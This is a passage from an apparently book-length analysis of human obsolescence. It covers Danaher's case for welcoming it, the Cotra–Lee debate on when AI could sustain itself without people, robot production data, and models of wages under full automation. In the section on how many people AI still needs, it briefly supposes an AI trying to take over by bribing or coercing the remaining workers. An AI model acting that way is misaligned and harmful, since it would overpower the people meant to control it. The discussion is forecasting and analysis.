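### Danaher's reasons to welcome obsolescence

Many mathematicians are unhappy all the same. In September Ken Ono, who left academia for the company Axiom Math, told a group of about 150 students and staff at Berkeley that the profession they were training for might not exist when they graduated. The audience was angry and frustrated, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

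Danaher imagines a similar case. Albert has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and trains for twenty years, but a robot outperforms him just as he finishes. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but blames it partly on a culture that taught him to see a successful career as the main route to happiness. He gives two reasons why people might welcome obsolescence if the culture changed.

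One argument that obsolescence can be good is that society's demands are not always worth meeting. A fit young man in Nazi Germany would have been under great pressure to serve the regime, while an older or weaker man might have escaped it because the regime had no use for him. Danaher thinks a milder form of this pressure exists today, because most people have to work to live, and so must learn skills and follow careers they may not want. The eighteenth-century French writer Madame de Lambert thought that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". Obsolescence could likewise free people to choose their own standards.

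Danaher's other reason is that changing the culture may be the best way to cope with automation. If machines supply better and cheaper goods, and the main drawback is that people feel useless, then a society that did not judge people by their usefulness would get the goods without that drawback. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that each practice has its own standards of excellence. A chess player can become more decisive and more gracious, and a baker can become a better baker, even if nobody needs the bread. MacIntyre adds that an activity must make sense within a person's life and community, so someone who believes that only economic contribution counts, and whose neighbours agree, is unlikely to find a good life in chess.

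Danaher also thinks losing to machines would be easier to bear than losing to enhanced people. Workers have a reason to support one another when a factory closes because nobody wants its product, but they have a reason for resentment when the owner dismisses half of them for poor performance.

In his earlier work, Danaher was more worried about life outside the workplace. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomed the automation of work but warned that automating the rest of life would block human achievement and make people passive recipients of benefits. On the FUTURES Podcast, he said that much of life's meaning comes from making a difference to the world, and that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens. Games preserve that link only within the game, so people who need to affect the world outside it could still lose something important in a culture of obsolescence.

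### Income, power and who sets the standards

In the same interview, Danaher said that the loss of work would deprive people of income as well as meaning, but his argument about coherence addresses only meaning. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that the number of jobs in mathematics will depend on how society values and funds it. They take some comfort from endowments that universities generally can spend only on mathematics. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the academic research community in American mathematics numbers roughly 8,000 people. A rich country could easily support that many people for the cultural value of their work, but most workers have no endowment and do jobs that nobody would fund for that reason.

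The argument also does not show that people would keep their power. In the Nazi example, being useless is an advantage only if the regime treats useless people humanely, which Danaher admits "could be a big if". If Duvenaud is right that states treat people well because they need them, becoming useless frees people from unwelcome demands but also removes a reason for states to treat them well.

The argument also assumes that people will keep deciding what counts as worthwhile. Braverman, a professor at Princeton, defends this assumption by saying that humans are "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased", so mathematicians are entitled to change what they reward once proofs become easy to produce. He compares them to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for marking gold down the same day someone discovered how to make it from lead. He adds that AI cannot decide what matters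 to us.

That seems right, but AI could still influence what people care about, and people's values may not determine what happens. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and denied that the release advanced the subject. The association speaks only for its members, as Aaronson pointed out, but even if all mathematicians had objected, they could not have stopped a company from publishing. They could still decide what to admire, but they had less control over which problems got solved and when.

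A being can also be both loved and obsolete. People still breed, race and love horses, but hardly any freight company uses them. Humans might value one another as much as ever even after the economy could run without them. They would be in a better position than horses only if they still controlled enough wealth and power to look after themselves.

Danaher's argument is therefore compatible with all four readings of the prediction. It does count against the more extreme claim that people would be of no use for anything, even to each other, but few forecasters claim that.

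The economic reading still holds because, as Danaher himself says, employers value work mainly for its results. Every industry could reach what Ajeya Cotra calls supremacy, the point at which removing people would raise output, even while chess clubs and friendships flourished. The political reading also holds. Some people enjoy campaigning and voting for their own sake, but an election would lose most of its purpose if it could not change what a government did.

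On the biological reading, altered descendants could outperform ordinary humans in every field without spoiling anyone's friendships. They might still spoil games such as chess, because players can treat engines as outsiders but would find it harder to exclude their own enhanced children. The argument is not relevant to the demographic reading, since people in a much smaller population could have just as many reasons to play, talk and prove theorems.

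## Could AI keep itself running without people?

Every AI system today depends on human labour. People run the power stations, mine the raw materials, operate the chip plants and replace whatever breaks, and if they all stopped, the data centres would soon shut down. An economy in which machines did most other jobs would still need people for this work. Ajeya Cotra thinks this dependence will probably end by 2036. She published a forecast of advanced AI in 2020 and now works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

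### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone to replace AGI, a term she thinks has become too vague to be worth arguing over. AI would reach this milestone if the systems and their physical infrastructure could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

To keep AI running without people, robots would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips, and eventually replace them all. The AI systems could at first multiply by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware. This would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres, power stations and the robots that do all this work.

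To keep growing for long, AIs would also have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones became scarce, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks that this would take science well beyond what humans know, and that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines resembling bacteria.

The milestone depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations, even AI capable of running them might not be able to build enough robots to keep the grid running after everyone died. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the handover to take decades. Cotra doubts that it would lag the technology by more than a couple of years, because AI companies already automate their own work as fast as they can and could take over suppliers that were slow to do the same.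 Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and electricity grids, which have their own regulators and which AI companies mostly don't own.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines that could survive without people might still do much better with them. To distinguish needing people from benefiting from them, Cotra asks in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, how much output a sector would lose if its people were removed. In every major sector, the loss would always have been 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters have transformed farming, but without farmers they would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as everyone would have starved without farmers in the year 1000.

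She defines three thresholds. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. The table applies them to an imaginary farming region that grows 1,000 tonnes of wheat a year with people and machines and 50 tonnes with people alone.

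| Stage | Machines alone (tonnes) | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Adequacy | 10 | 99% | 95% |
| Parity | 60 | 94% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 1,050 | 5% gain | 95% |

The two losses don't add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Machines can reach parity while people are still vital. In this region, they reach it when they can grow 60 tonnes alone, and sending the farmers away would still be a catastrophe. Parity is harder to reach in a sector where people can manage without machines. If AI researchers could make half their present progress without AI, AI would have to make more than half of it alone to reach parity.

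AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess engine can draw against another engine, but only by deferring to their own engine on every move, and feeding the person costs money. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would therefore leave the human out.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers chips, chip plants, equipment makers, power stations and everything else AI runs on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates for parity in each sector. The other dates in this table come from her own account or from the order in which AI must cross the thresholds.

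| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, possibly already | Before production parity |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency, but a chip industry that barely worked for a year and then failed would be adequate without being self-sufficient. Nobody is likely to notice when AI research becomes adequate, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it.

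In Cotra's account, progress in research drives progress in production. At research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The systems they built would learn new skills, such as controlling robots, running a mine or making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI better than any human expert at remote work could use human labour to build its first robots, and might be making more of itself without human help within a year or two.

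Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives later median dates of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032. The three forecasts are not fully independent, because Greenblatt uses Cotra's definitions and the METR model simplifies the one behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

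Greenblatt also warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate the time between milestones. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later medians back. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects the second milestone about 1.75 years later. The two and a half years between Cotra's parity dates may similarly overstate the gap she expects.

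In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra estimated a 2.5 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI would arrive by the end of the year, and a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she was calling her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Those forecasts concerned work done on computers, where her critics disagree with her least.

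### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee thought the chance of it happening within twenty years was less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

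Lee, the sceptic in this debate, has a median forecast of about 2076, thirty years before 2106. Lee therefore also thinks that AI will probably be able to keep itself running without people within the lifetime of a child born in 2026. That child would be about fifty at Lee's median date, but probably no older than ten on Cotra's forecast.

Lee expects humanoid robots to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion machines, and he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists. He bases his forecast on years of reporting on robots. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but most places still don't have its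 robots. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects reliability, repairs and thin profits.

### Hands and durable bodies

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is their software rather than their hardware, as with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing designs much more useful, and manufacturers would only have to build more of them.

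Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, because dancing is mostly a matter of physics. Picking up something fragile is harder for them because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors and can make very fine movements. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the data to train robots to do this because they don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels. She also gave the usual reply that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for poor cameras.

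Robots' poor hands may matter less than Lee fears. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, note that one company's robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, with bigger knobs, for instance. But somebody would have to redesign machines throughout the supply chain.

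Lee's stronger objection is that robots are less durable than human bodies. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Aircraft outdo birds in many ways, but engineers can't build one that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Lee thinks the human body might similarly have advantages that steel and plastic can't match.

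Robots could still be self-sufficient without lasting as long as people, provided they do more work than their upkeep requires. Suppose a robot works for 150 hours before something fails. If the repair takes 15 hours of robot labour, including the time to make the new part, the robots spend about a tenth of their time on upkeep. If it takes 150 hours, they have little time for anything except repairing one another. A business needs more than self-sufficiency, because it won't buy a robot that costs more to run than a worker. Cotra expects companies to automate the supply chain for profit, so the date when robots become self-sufficient will probably depend on when they can compete with workers on cost.

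### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI systems that had read every textbook would still lack this knowledge.

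Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it could do an unfamiliar task badly at first and then improve by trial and error, so a gap in its knowledge would not stop it from keeping itself running.

Lee questioned whether automating chip plants would be profitable, because most routine tasks there are probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and attempts to build plants in the United States run short of trained people. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the hard part might be getting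 the experts' knowledge to the United States.

That difficulty is a reason to want AI that has the knowledge, since anyone could copy the AI to a new plant overnight. Cotra's first reply is therefore fairly strong for chip plants. As Collier pointed out, it is weaker for the thousands of firms that supply them with chemicals, valves and bearings, because each has much less to gain from an AI trained on its own process. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that learn from a very wide range of tasks, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. Without such robots, her ten-year forecast would be hard to defend.

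### The last 1 per cent

Lee doesn't expect most firms to want a humanoid robot, because a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply, and a person can bring it the parts. He expects automation to continue this way, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people doing the rest.

The work left for people could still employ many of them because it is spread across so many places. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles, pulling fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces, and doing whatever the machines can't at a mine in Chile. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work at a mine with 200 staff, two full-time jobs would be left. But if someone had to be on site at all hours, the mine would need at least five people working 40-hour weeks. Growth would also add work for people, and if production rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of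 the work would be as much as people do now.

Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support an AI civilisation, with millions of robots doing everything else. Lee thought it would take more people, first suggesting tens of millions, then saying it might be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that guess and Lee's first estimate were both right, a great deal of automation might barely reduce the number of people AI needs, because the industry would be growing at the same time.

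The number of people AI still needs matters for power as well as for jobs. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can replace human bodies, an AI could in theory make all of a society's important decisions, while people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. He hopes nobody would put up with it. Those people would be politically obsolete, but the economy would still need their work. Tens of millions of them, scattered around the world, could refuse to work, and Duvenaud's argument that people are safe while they are needed would still apply. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over might be able to bribe or coerce enough of them.

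### How far AI and robots had come by late 2026

AI improved very quickly in 2026 at work done on a computer. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is fast progress towards Cotra's research thresholds, but the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed any of them, because the work that people still led might be the part that everything else depends on. Epoch AI, a research group, has made a more detailed assessment, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

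The change is as large outside AI companies. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model still fell short on most of the projects, none of which involved physical work.

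In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This supports Cotra's view that better brains will make existing bodies more useful. But simulated motors don't wear out unless someone programs them to, so the result isn't evidence against Lee's points about repair.

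In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Both debaters could cite this result. A humanoid did useful work in a real factory, as Cotra expects. But at a 4 per cent failure rate, a robot making 500 attempts in a shift would fail about 20 times, and somebody would have to deal with those failures, as Lee describes.

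Robot production is growing fast, though nobody seems to know exactly how fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000 by the research firm Counterpoint, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 by the end of September.

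Many of these robots are not replacing workers. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told the Global Times that long-term maintenance was an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

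If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000. Reaching 100 million a year would take about eleven more doublings. That would happen in 2032 if the total doubled every six months, but not until about 2059 if it doubled every three years, the average across the five kinds of robot that Denain and Rivière studied. The assumed doubling time could account for most of the difference between Cotra and Lee.

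Denain and Rivière think the recent growth rate for humanoids is unlikely to be typical, because it starts from a small number. They also looked at what would limit production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, regardless of cost, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

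If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At the higher rate, factories would build 25 to 50 million from 2031 through 2035, about the number of people Cotra guesses AI now depends on. Manufacturing limits therefore don't rule out her date. But this calculation assumes robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027, and it doesn't subtract those that wear out. It also leaves out robots that build other robots, which could make production grow faster.

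### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. If hands are poor, she wants to know whether that is because engineers don't know how to make a good one, or because they could build one for $100 million but have no customers. She also expects general-purpose robot software to improve noticeably, and would push back her forecast for robots if it stagnated. Stagnation would not rule out her other route to AI self-sufficiency, in which a superintelligence invents microscopic machines that copy themselves.

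Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in numbers would count against his view even if the robots were not very good. Shipments in 2026 already count against it, though less so if most of the robots are greeting visitors at theme parks. He would be more impressed if firms could put humanoids straight into a growing share of ordinary jobs, since he could then imagine them doing all the work after another decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but firms bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

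Cotra disagrees about that last sign, because specialised machines could also take over more and more of the supply chain. She most wants a map of everything that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, with the number of people each part needs. Repeating the count every year would show how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that the first count would be in the tens of millions.

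## Would human work still pay enough to live on?

Even if machines could run the economy by themselves, some people might still have jobs, because employers might still find them worth paying. Economists who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But to live on a job, a person must earn at least a subsistence wage, which is just enough to stay alive.

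### Work without a living wage

Suppose an AI system can check 100 X-rays or answer 50 letters in an hour, while a clerk can check 2 X-rays or answer 10 letters. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up two X-rays for each letter it answers, while the clerk gives up only a fifth of an X-ray. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in letters. By spending an hour answering ten letters, the clerk frees 12 minutes of the AI's time, enough to check 20 X-rays, whereas the clerk could have checked only 2 in that hour.

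The same numbers also limit the clerk's pay. Each hour the clerk works frees 12 minutes of AI time, and the employer will not pay more than that time is worth. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $50, the clerk can earn up to $10 an hour. If AI becomes so plentiful that an extra hour of it is worth only $1, the limit falls to 20 cents an hour. The clerk still has the comparative advantage, because that depends only on how the clerk and the AI compare across tasks.

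Even the clerk's job is not quite certain. If a desk and a manager's attention cost the firm more than 20 cents an hour, the firm does better without the clerk. A minimum wage would have a similar effect, since nobody could lawfully hire the clerk for 20 cents an hour. Matthew Barnett points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that a job can always exist for someone who will accept little enough pay, or none.

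### Wages in an economy that runs on compute

The clerk's pay depends on what AI time is worth, and the economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen to that value in a whole economy. In the model that Restrepo (2025) sets out in *We Won't be Missed*, the amount of each type of work *w* that gets done is

X(w) = L(w) + Q(w)/a(w)

Here *L* is the human labour used in the work, *Q* is the compute (computing resources) used in it, and *a* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. For example, if replacing an hour of nursing takes 50 units of compute, 10 hours of nurses' time plus 500 units of compute provide 20 hours of nursing.

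Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which *a* is finite for every type of work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. A finite *a* means automating a job is possible, though it may cost more than it is worth. Restrepo treats the human touch the same way. A machine therapist might need an enormous amount of compute to make up for not being human, but he doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because the AI lacked warmth.

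The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, science and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and possibly his own profession as examples.

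Suppose that only people could produce energy. As compute grew, the rest of the economy would expand while the energy supply stayed fixed, and the price of energy would rise until it became profitable to replace the workers, however much compute that took. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so compute ends up doing at least some of the work in each. Restrepo notes that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't require AI to specialise in a few tasks and leave the rest to people. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

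From then on, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If replacing a nurse for an hour would take 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $1 of goods elsewhere, a hospital would pay the nurse $50 an hour. People who can do several kinds of work earn most from the one that saves the most compute. Pay for supplementary work has the same limit, because employers would automate it if people charged more than the compute would cost.

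Output grows in step with compute, but the number of people and the compute each of them saves do not. Suppose all work is automated to some degree. If machines supply nine times as much effective compute as human workers do, labour receives 10 per cent of all income. If they supply 99 times as much, labour receives 1 per cent. The wage is the same in both cases. Labour's share falls towards zero only because everything else grows.

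Restrepo gives no date for this, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computers' total capacity, a gap of 16 to 23 doublings. If computing capacity doubled every two years from 2023, it would match the brains between about 2056 and 2069. Nobody knows whether replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, but if it did, labour's share would be about half by then. Restrepo thinks computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make labour's share negligible on any of these figures.

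### Why average pay might still rise

Although labour's share vanishes in the model, total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a group of workers with the usual mix of skills to a zone without AGI, where they produce things the old way. They would produce as much there as they did before AGI. If they were adding less than that to the AGI economy, someone could profit by moving them to the zone. In a competitive economy that maximises output, no such opportunity remains, so the group must already earn at least as much as it used to.

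This concerns the group's total pay, and individuals can do much worse. A bookkeeper whose only skill takes 2 units of compute to replace would earn $2 an hour in the example above, however well the nurses did. On the way to the final state, if a shortage of compute holds automation back, wages change gradually as machines take over one task after another. If a task can't be automated because no one has found the right algorithm, firms automate it as soon as someone does. A worker's pay can then drop suddenly, especially if it was the last task for which people with that skill were still scarce.

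Human work could pay better than ever and still be close to obsolete in the economic sense. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse". In his AGI economy, output would barely change if that happened. That economy would not have reached what Cotra calls supremacy, because removing people would still reduce output slightly.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in their published reply, *Discussion*. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, but they point out that going from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers. They cite earlier research in which Thompson and the economist David Autor found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to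 stop paying workers what their work is worth.

The proof also requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues suggest that rare earth minerals, for example, might limit growth regardless of AGI. Restrepo accepts that workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, and that the argument for higher wages then fails. He answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. Even so, a worker who rents a home and owns no land could end up worse off.

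Some of the criticisms favour workers. Compute could hardly replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. People also spend more of their income on things like entertainment and health care as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computers for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, their evidence about AI's abilities is out of date. In October 2025 they noted that the best AI had scored 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which people average 62 per cent, but later systems have scored far higher.

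### How wages could fall below subsistence

In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence level at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years of January 2025, and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He gives no figure for 2106, but if the extra probability were spread evenly between 2045 and 2125, the chance by then would be nearly 60 per cent. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can replace people in all work, including physical tasks.

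His argument depends on resources that investment cannot increase. Let *N* be effective labour, meaning human workers plus AI systems counted as the number of workers they could replace. Suppose output is *N* to the power 0.7, with the remaining 0.3 reflecting a fixed supply of land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is 0.7 × N⁻⁰·³. If AI multiplies effective labour by 100, output rises about 25-fold, but the wage falls by about three-quarters, for example from $20 an hour to $5.

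Better technology could make up the difference if it raised productivity fourfold. That would take about 70 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or less than 15 years at 10 per cent. Wages therefore depend on whether productivity grows fast enough to offset the growth in effective labour. If effective labour doubled every year, productivity would have to rise by 23 per cent a year to keep wages level.

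Even then, people might struggle to pay for anything that uses a lot of land. In the example, the income from each acre rises 25-fold while the wage falls to a quarter, so an hour's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before. A fourfold rise in productivity brings the wage back to $20 but raises rents to 100 times their original level, so an hour's pay still rents only a hundredth as much land. Unless farms and homes came to need far less land, people could be unable to afford food or somewhere to sleep, however cheap machines became. Moravec forecast that robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life in the same way.

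The figure of 0.3 makes a large difference. The economist Philip Trammell notes that owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today. If their share were 5 per cent, a hundredfold increase in effective labour would cut wages by only about a fifth. But a small share would only delay the problem, because a millionfold increase would still halve wages.

Barnett thinks that soon after AGI arrives, AI systems might multiply faster than factories and railways, leaving too little equipment for everyone to work with, though faster innovation could well outweigh this for many years. In the long run, he argues, innovation must slow down, because growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth will end eventually, but we can infer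 almost nothing from it about the next 80 years. A crash in wages by 2106 would require AI to multiply too fast for productivity to keep up, or technology to approach its physical limits unusually soon.

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down to subsistence because farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the survivors' labor would become more valuable. AI removes that lower limit. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts. If an AI system could do the same work on 10 watts, it would still be worth running at a wage too low to feed a person.

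### Conditions under which wages rise or fall

Trammell argues that people on both sides of this question are often too confident because they overlook their own assumptions. Almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages depend on both. If labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent while output grew tenfold, wages would not change. If output instead grew a hundredfold, wages would be ten times as high.

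In his analysis, the result depends on how easily machines can replace people and on returns to scale, which is how much output grows when the numbers of workers and machines grow together. Doubling both doubles output under constant returns, less than doubles it under decreasing returns, as in the land example, and more than doubles it under increasing returns, perhaps because a larger economy allows more specialisation. The table shows the effect of full automation on wages if machines are abundant and people do not otherwise become more productive.

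| | Decreasing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people imperfectly | Unclear | Wages rise | Wages rise |
| Machines replace people perfectly | Wages fall | Unclear | Wages rise |

To illustrate imperfect replacement with constant returns, suppose output is (√K + √L)², where *K* is machinery and *L* is labour. Machines can produce output without people, but they produce more with them. With one unit of each, output is 4, the wage is 2 and labour's share is 50 per cent. With 100 units of machinery and one of labour, output is 121 and the wage is 11, more than five times as high, but labour's share falls to 9 per cent.

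Barnett's argument belongs in the bottom left corner of the table. Restrepo's model assumes constant returns, so the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level no matter how much compute there is, and the wage settles with it. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, but an economy with a hundred times as much effective labour would be very different.

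He also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land. People are productive partly because they have tools, vehicles and buildings. If factories without workers become much more profitable, investors will put their money there and stop replacing equipment that needs an operator. Workers will then have less equipment and produce less. Wages will hold up only if the technology that helps people also keeps improving fairly quickly, though not necessarily as fast as the technology that replaces them.

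### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which engines replaced in nearly all their work. American farming and transport still depended on horses in 1910. By 1950 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak, and by 1960, 85 per cent.

Leontief's warning about human workers has not come true so far, and most economists dismiss the comparison with horses. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has mostly stayed well below that since. But demand for horses also held up for a long time as transport improved. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the demand for horses, because people shipped far more goods. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. However, trains also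 brought passengers and freight to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Someone looking at that record in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that machines were good for horses. Canals and railways took over particular tasks, but the internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses at almost everything. This took several decades because early tractors were huge and could not work between rows of growing crops. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Horses became cheaper to feed as tractors spread (the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930), but the value of their work fell faster than the cost of their upkeep. The history of human wages since 1800 is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because no machine in that period could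 replace people at almost everything.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should do better than horses. First, AI is an imperfect substitute for people, because one AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. When AI's advantage varies by task like this, more AI makes people more productive, since each person can free AI for the work it does best. He thinks horses had no such protection, because an engine is about a hundred times better than a horse at everything a horse does. Second, people can use new technology and horses cannot, so a farmer with a tractor still earns a living when food gets cheaper. Third, people own the machines and can spend the income from them on things that other people make, such as restaurant meals and live performances.

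He also points out that over the past three centuries low-skilled workers have had to compete with ever more people who were better than them at any given task, yet their pay rose. He first attributed this to comparative advantage, but later mostly to new technology and investment. The precedent is also limited because those competitors all had to eat, so none could work for less than it cost to feed a person.

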